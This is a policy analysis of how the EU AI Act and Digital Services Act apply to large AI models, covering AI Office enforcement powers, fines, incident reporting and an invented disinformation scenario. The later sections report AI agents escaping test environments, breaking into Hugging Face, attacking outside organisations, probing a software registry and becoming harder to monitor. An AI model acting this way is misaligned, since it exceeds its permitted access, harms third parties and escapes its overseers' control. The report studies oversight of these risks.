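The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both apply to a model that is part of a very large service. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI systems and models embedded in designated platforms or search engines are subject to the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules. For such models, the recital presumes that the provider has met its corresponding AI Act duties, unless someone identifies a significant systemic risk in the model that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

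For the model behind ChatGPT, effects on elections fall under the presumption because the Digital Services Act covers them. The risk that the model evades human control would fall under the exception because the Act's list includes nothing like it. The presumption does not apply to the invented video, because the consultancy made it with a separate product. Most providers of large models also sell access to other firms, so they must still make the full Article 55 assessment.

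The wording does not specify who has to identify the additional risks, so a provider that never looks for any might claim the presumption indefinitely. It also covers models that "are subject to" the Digital Services Act's rules, even if no one has assessed them under those rules.

Since 2024, X has built its chatbot Grok into its social network to generate text and images and to add context to users' posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Under a literal reading of recital 118, the provider of Grok's model would be presumed to have met its duties even though nobody had examined the model's effects on X. But a recital cannot cancel a duty in an article, so the better reading is that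 the presumption holds only as far as the platform's assessment covers the model.

The Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026, after users made Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 images showing children. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions. One is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, such as illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. The other is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing Grok's functions. The Commission does not name elections or disinformation among the risks.

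At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation of how X recommends posts to include X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. This investigation is closer to the invented campaign, because the recommendation system largely determines how many people see a video.

The Commission had not announced a decision on Grok by early December 2026. It has fined X €120 million in a separate case, partly over X's misleading "verified" badges. X is challenging that fine, the first under the Digital Services Act, and in September 2026 the United States asked the court to let it intervene on X's side, as CP24's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reports.

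Although the Grok case is about sexual images, it could affect how platforms handle false political content. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that platforms should have to include such products in their assessments. If the Commission agrees, X would also have to examine what Grok tells users who ask whether the candidate's confession is real. A decision on related systems might also help settle whether ChatGPT's duties extend to ordinary conversation.

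### Where no one is responsible

If the consultancy uses a downloaded model and switches off the marking, the developer may have met all its duties, and no company can close the consultancy's account. The AI Act still applies to the consultancy, even if it is based outside the EU, because the output is used in the EU, but an authority would struggle to fine a firm it cannot identify or reach.

Voters who forward the video to friends do not have to label it, because they are acting privately. Private messages also fall outside Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which cover content that a platform spreads to the public. Those articles do not apply to a forum with two million users either, although a false story can start there and move to larger sites.

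The most important gap probably concerns smaller chatbots. Suppose a company in the member state offers a chatbot with five million users, built on another firm's model. The company must tell users that they are talking to a machine and mark the chatbot's text as machine-generated, but neither Act requires it to check whether the chatbot's answers about candidates are true. The model's provider may have concluded that accidental errors are not a systemic risk. If the chatbot repeats the fake confession, nobody may have had a duty to test for that.

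No one has to assess the campaign as a whole, either. The model's provider may find that its model adds little to what older ones can do. The social network may find that 400 accounts are a small problem, and the chatbot's operator may find that few people ask about the candidate. The Commission supervises the large companies in this chain under both Acts, so it could compare their assessments. The Digital Services Act provides for a yearly public report on the most prominent systemic risks of very large platforms and search engines, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models.

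## How the AI Office supervises and enforces the rules

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to make providers of general-purpose models answer questions, open their models to inspection, and change a model or take it off the market. It can also fine them. Article 88 of the AI Act assigns this work to the AI Office. A national authority has no such powers over a model, but it can ask the Commission to use them. An authority investigating a tool for campaign e-mails, for example, could ask the Commission to examine the model the tool uses.

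Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor providers at any time, including by checking whether signatories follow the Code of Practice. To help with this, the European Commission has set up a whistleblower tool for people who work with a provider, and a channel through which firms that build on a model can complain about its provider. Everyone else can use a complaint tool that covers only AI systems the AI Office supervises. A researcher could use it to complain about ChatGPT, but not to report a suspicion that a model's provider never assessed the risk of disinformation.

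### From questions to withdrawal

If the AI Office suspected, for example, that a provider had underestimated its model's ability to run a network of fake accounts, it would normally question the provider first and take stronger measures only if the answers were unsatisfactory.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and point out the possible fines. The AI Office could ask for the records of the provider's tests with fake accounts, the scores of the older models it used for comparison, and figures on the customers it has banned for running networks of such accounts.

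If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Office can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The experts could then have the model run several hundred accounts on a closed copy of a social network. They would learn most from a version without safeguards, but Article 92 does not mention such versions, so a provider might dispute whether it has to supply one.

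Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 without an evaluation. Risk assessment falls under Article 55, so the AI Office cannot use such an order to avoid the evaluation when a provider's risk assessment is poor. In the example, the AI Office would have to evaluate the model before it could demand identity checks for customers who run hundreds of accounts.

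The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 does not require an evaluation first, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. However, a court would be very unlikely to accept the withdrawal of a major model without good evidence.

Withdrawing a model may also achieve less than it seems to. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Trinity College Dublin researcher Harshvardhan Pandit points out that a provider can say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. He would rather clarify which safeguards the AI Office can require for the future, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider has solved a safety problem.

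Many cases may end without an order. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider, and if the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies and the Commission makes no formal finding that they broke the law. This could suit cases of manipulation, because a provider might agree to monitor networks of accounts more closely without the Commission having to prove that the provider's earlier tests were inadequate.

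### How large a fine can be

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion can be fined up to €1.5 billion, while one with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

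The same maximum fine applies whether a provider fails to meet a duty such as those in Article 55, ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model, or disobeys an order. The percentage is lower than the 6% possible under the Digital Services Act and the 4% under the EU's data protection law. Even so, Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

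The Commission can fine a provider only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. This is hard to prove for a risk that nobody knows how to measure well. A provider that never tested its model for manipulation would find it hard to deny negligence, but one that ran a weak test could argue that no better test was generally accepted. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must also tell the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

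### Signatories and other providers

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and in May 2026 Christoph still described it as the most prominent non-signatory. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included none of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

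All of these companies have the same legal duties if they place a systemic-risk model on the EU market, but the AI Office checks them differently depending on whether they signed the Code. For signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the Code, and the Commission promises them increased trust in its guidelines. Other providers have to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code measure by measure. They can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

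The Commission also takes a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. It promised that until August 2026, if signatories had not fully implemented the Code straight after signing, it would treat them as acting in good faith and help them to comply.

As a non-signatory, Meta does not have to define a tier for harmful manipulation or send the AI Office a report before each release. The office has to ask Meta for evidence that it receives from Google automatically, which could make disinformation risks from non-signatories easier to overlook. However, it can question Meta more often and in more detail, which could offset this. The office may learn little by questioning a Chinese developer whose model people download and run themselves.

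The AI Office still scrutinises companies that sign. The two providers it has questioned most closely so far, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both signatories.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a false answer to a simple request, but not for failing to answer. To compel an answer, it must issue a formal decision. A similar procedure seems to apply to the AI Office's requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an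 unanswered request with a second one, after which the company risks a fine.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv within days. She did not name the recipients but said that they included developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. She described questions on four subjects:

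- how providers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked about copyright at more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Probably far fewer companies had to explain their safety measures, since according to Mätzler only providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. Some reports, such as Radiocor's *AI*, merge the two sets of questions and give the impression that about 30 companies had to explain their safety measures.

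None of the known questions directly concerns harmful manipulation. The question on monitoring comes closest, since a provider that looks for misuse after release may notice a customer running fake accounts. The choice of subjects is understandable after a summer of security incidents, but it means the AI Office has not yet publicly tested what providers do about disinformation.

### What has happened since August

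Two of these incidents dominated the following months. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had reported that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

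A month later the AI Office used the first of its formal powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from both companies. The AI Office had decided that the documents they disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

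The Commission's questions became more detailed in the autumn. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced any model evaluation under Article 92, any order under Article 93 or any fine.

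### When a provider must report a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
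- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for signatories.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's control | 5 days |
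| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The period begins when the signatory learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

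The Code sets a specific deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) does not list them as a separate item. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it must report a break-in only if it led to one of the listed results, such as serious harm to property. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

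### Whether a disinformation campaign could qualify

Article 3(49) does not include a changed vote or a loss of trust in the news among the results that make an incident "serious". If a foreign agency used a model to write 100,000 posts with false claims about a candidate, and the posts decided the election, the provider would have to report the campaign only if it also led to one of the listed results.

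Disinformation could lead to a serious incident through its effects on health or infrastructure. A campaign claiming that a vaccine was poisoned would have led indirectly to deaths if people died because they avoided the vaccine. False evacuation orders might disrupt a hospital or a railway, though the disruption would have to be both serious and irreversible to qualify. The provider might not learn of its model's connection to the incident for months, and the reporting period would not begin until it did.

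The reference to fundamental rights is more promising for elections but still covers only part of the problem. It applies only if someone breaches a legal obligation, and EU law does not generally forbid political lies. A campaign that secretly used data on voters' political opinions to target them with false posts would breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but sending the same posts to everyone would not. One could also rely on the Act's ban on manipulative AI systems, but a breach is hard to prove.

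It is also unclear whether misuse counts as an "incident". It probably can, because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, but a provider could argue that an AI system that writes propaganda on request has not malfunctioned.

Providers will therefore rarely have to report an influence operation as a serious incident, and almost never one that they stop before it reaches anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on such operations anyway, but they choose which cases to publish and when. The AI Office could get more complete information by asking under Article 91 for all the operations a provider has detected over a given period.

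### The Hugging Face breach and other unreported incidents

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and compromised part of its infrastructure during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities. OpenAI published an account of the breach and informed the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this breach but that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents.

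Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's report to the AI Office, since the company may have sent it after publishing the post, or the AI Office may have known without telling Parliament. In both cases, the first information came from OpenAI, whose models had caused the damage.

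Other cases did not reach the AI Office through a formal report. In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made this public in September and said that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case but had received no incident report from the company. OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

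It is disputed what the agents did in the RubyGems case, and unclear whether their actions led to any of the results listed in Article 3(49), so Soares goes further than the known facts allow in writing that the Act required a report. Euractiv suggests more cautiously that OpenAI may interpret "serious" narrowly. In early September the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, but guidance with worked examples would do more to clarify which incidents meet the threshold.

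The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted more than 300 incidents of out-of-control AI in July, according to Radiocor. Most probably fall below the legal threshold, but the AI Office can judge that only if it knows the details, which the providers hold.

This dependence on providers would be even greater for disinformation. Hugging Face, a technology company, could examine its own servers and see that someone had broken in, but people who read a fake news site or argue with a fake account do not know they are being deceived. If the provider does not recognise or report the operation, the AI Office may have to wait until a platform or a journalist finds it.

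### Whether the duties reach models still in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's models were still being tested. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) both present the case as a test of how far the Act extends.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Testing "in real world conditions" is not excluded, but the Act uses this term for planned trials outside the laboratory, and the attack on Hugging Face was unplanned. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says in the article by Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. On this view, the Act does not apply to a model that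 the company has never deliberately released, even if it has escaped by accident.

The Commission takes the opposite position. It told Soares that the duties apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Several provisions support this. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Under certain conditions, Recital 97 exempts models that a company uses only internally, but it states that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The notification rules also imply that some duties exist before a model is finished.

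The Commission's position is strongest when the model being tested is a further development of one the provider already sells. The Commission counts everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as one model, so the provider already has duties for the version being tested. If a provider trains a new model and has not offered it to anyone, the exclusion in Article 2(8) is much harder to avoid, because neither a recital nor the Commission's guidelines can override an article.

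According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This could avoid part of the dispute, because the Commission would examine whether the companies had foreseen that a model might escape, rather than treat the test itself as unlawful. But Article 2(8) excludes the whole activity, so a court might not accept the distinction.

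Timing is also a problem, because the breach of Hugging Face happened in July, before the Commission could fine model providers. OpenAI had been subject to Article 55 for almost a year, but the Commission would probably have to base a fine on a failure that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that still did not consider an escape.

These powers do not all work equally well on unreleased models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and nothing in Article 92 clearly rules this out. A recall is pointless if no customer has the model. The Commission could perhaps restrict a planned release, but this would not stop the company's tests, where the breaches occurred.

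The gap matters less for disinformation than for cyberattacks, because a campaign needs access to a model and most propagandists get it only after release. The main exceptions are a stolen model and a company that secretly uses its own unreleased model to influence the public. In the second case, the company would be putting the model to real use rather than testing it, so the exclusion would be a poor defence.

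### Staff, pace and reliance on companies

The AI Office's AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 providers, which would give the unit roughly three to eight people for each provider. These staff have to read long technical reports on at least four kinds of risk, follow up incidents and prepare evaluations. The AI Omnibus has also given the AI Office more AI systems to supervise.

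Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models, so money alone would not quickly solve the problem. Benifei thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

The Commission also has outside help. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, advises the AI Office on testing models. The Commission has also sought contractors for technical work, with a separate contract for work on harmful manipulation. This help makes a small staff less of an obstacle to individual evaluations, but it does not replace permanent employees who know a provider's earlier reports and notice when a claim has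 changed.

Criticism of the pace has come from the Commission president's own political camp. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology, according to Uuk. The Commission sounded more confident in September, though it was not replying to Voss. Virkkunen said on 1 September that the Commission was ready to take every necessary step, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). When a journalist asked on 11 September whether the Act offered any way to deal with the incidents, Regnier said that it was "fully enforced". Asked about a proposal to slow AI development, a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares.

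The AI Office sent its requests after three weeks. If it opens investigations in December or January, it will have taken about as long as the Commission did under the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph points out that the team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience from competition law. A normal pace for EU enforcement may still be too slow for general-purpose AI, because a provider will probably replace its model several times during a two-year case.

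The Commission has so far used only the mildest of its powers, so "fully enforced" is still an exaggeration. Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, calls the requests a necessary but insufficient first step. He also summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and other organisations urge EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, withdrawal and fines.

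The letter also criticises the EU for relying on what providers report about themselves, and asks it to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. The Commission's questions about access for outside evaluators show that it is aware of the problem, but the answers, like Model Reports, are still statements by the providers.

Manipulation is one of the harder risks to verify. The AI Office can run a set of hacking tasks on a model in a few days, whereas a persuasion trial needs thousands of participants. If a provider claims that its model adds little to what propagandists can already do, data from platforms, which the Commission can obtain under the Digital Services Act, would be more useful than another laboratory test. According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the policy institute interface recommends that the AI Office and the Commission's Digital Services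 Act enforcement team link their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. The AI Office could then compare a provider's estimate with the number of fake accounts that platforms have found and the number of real people who responded to them.
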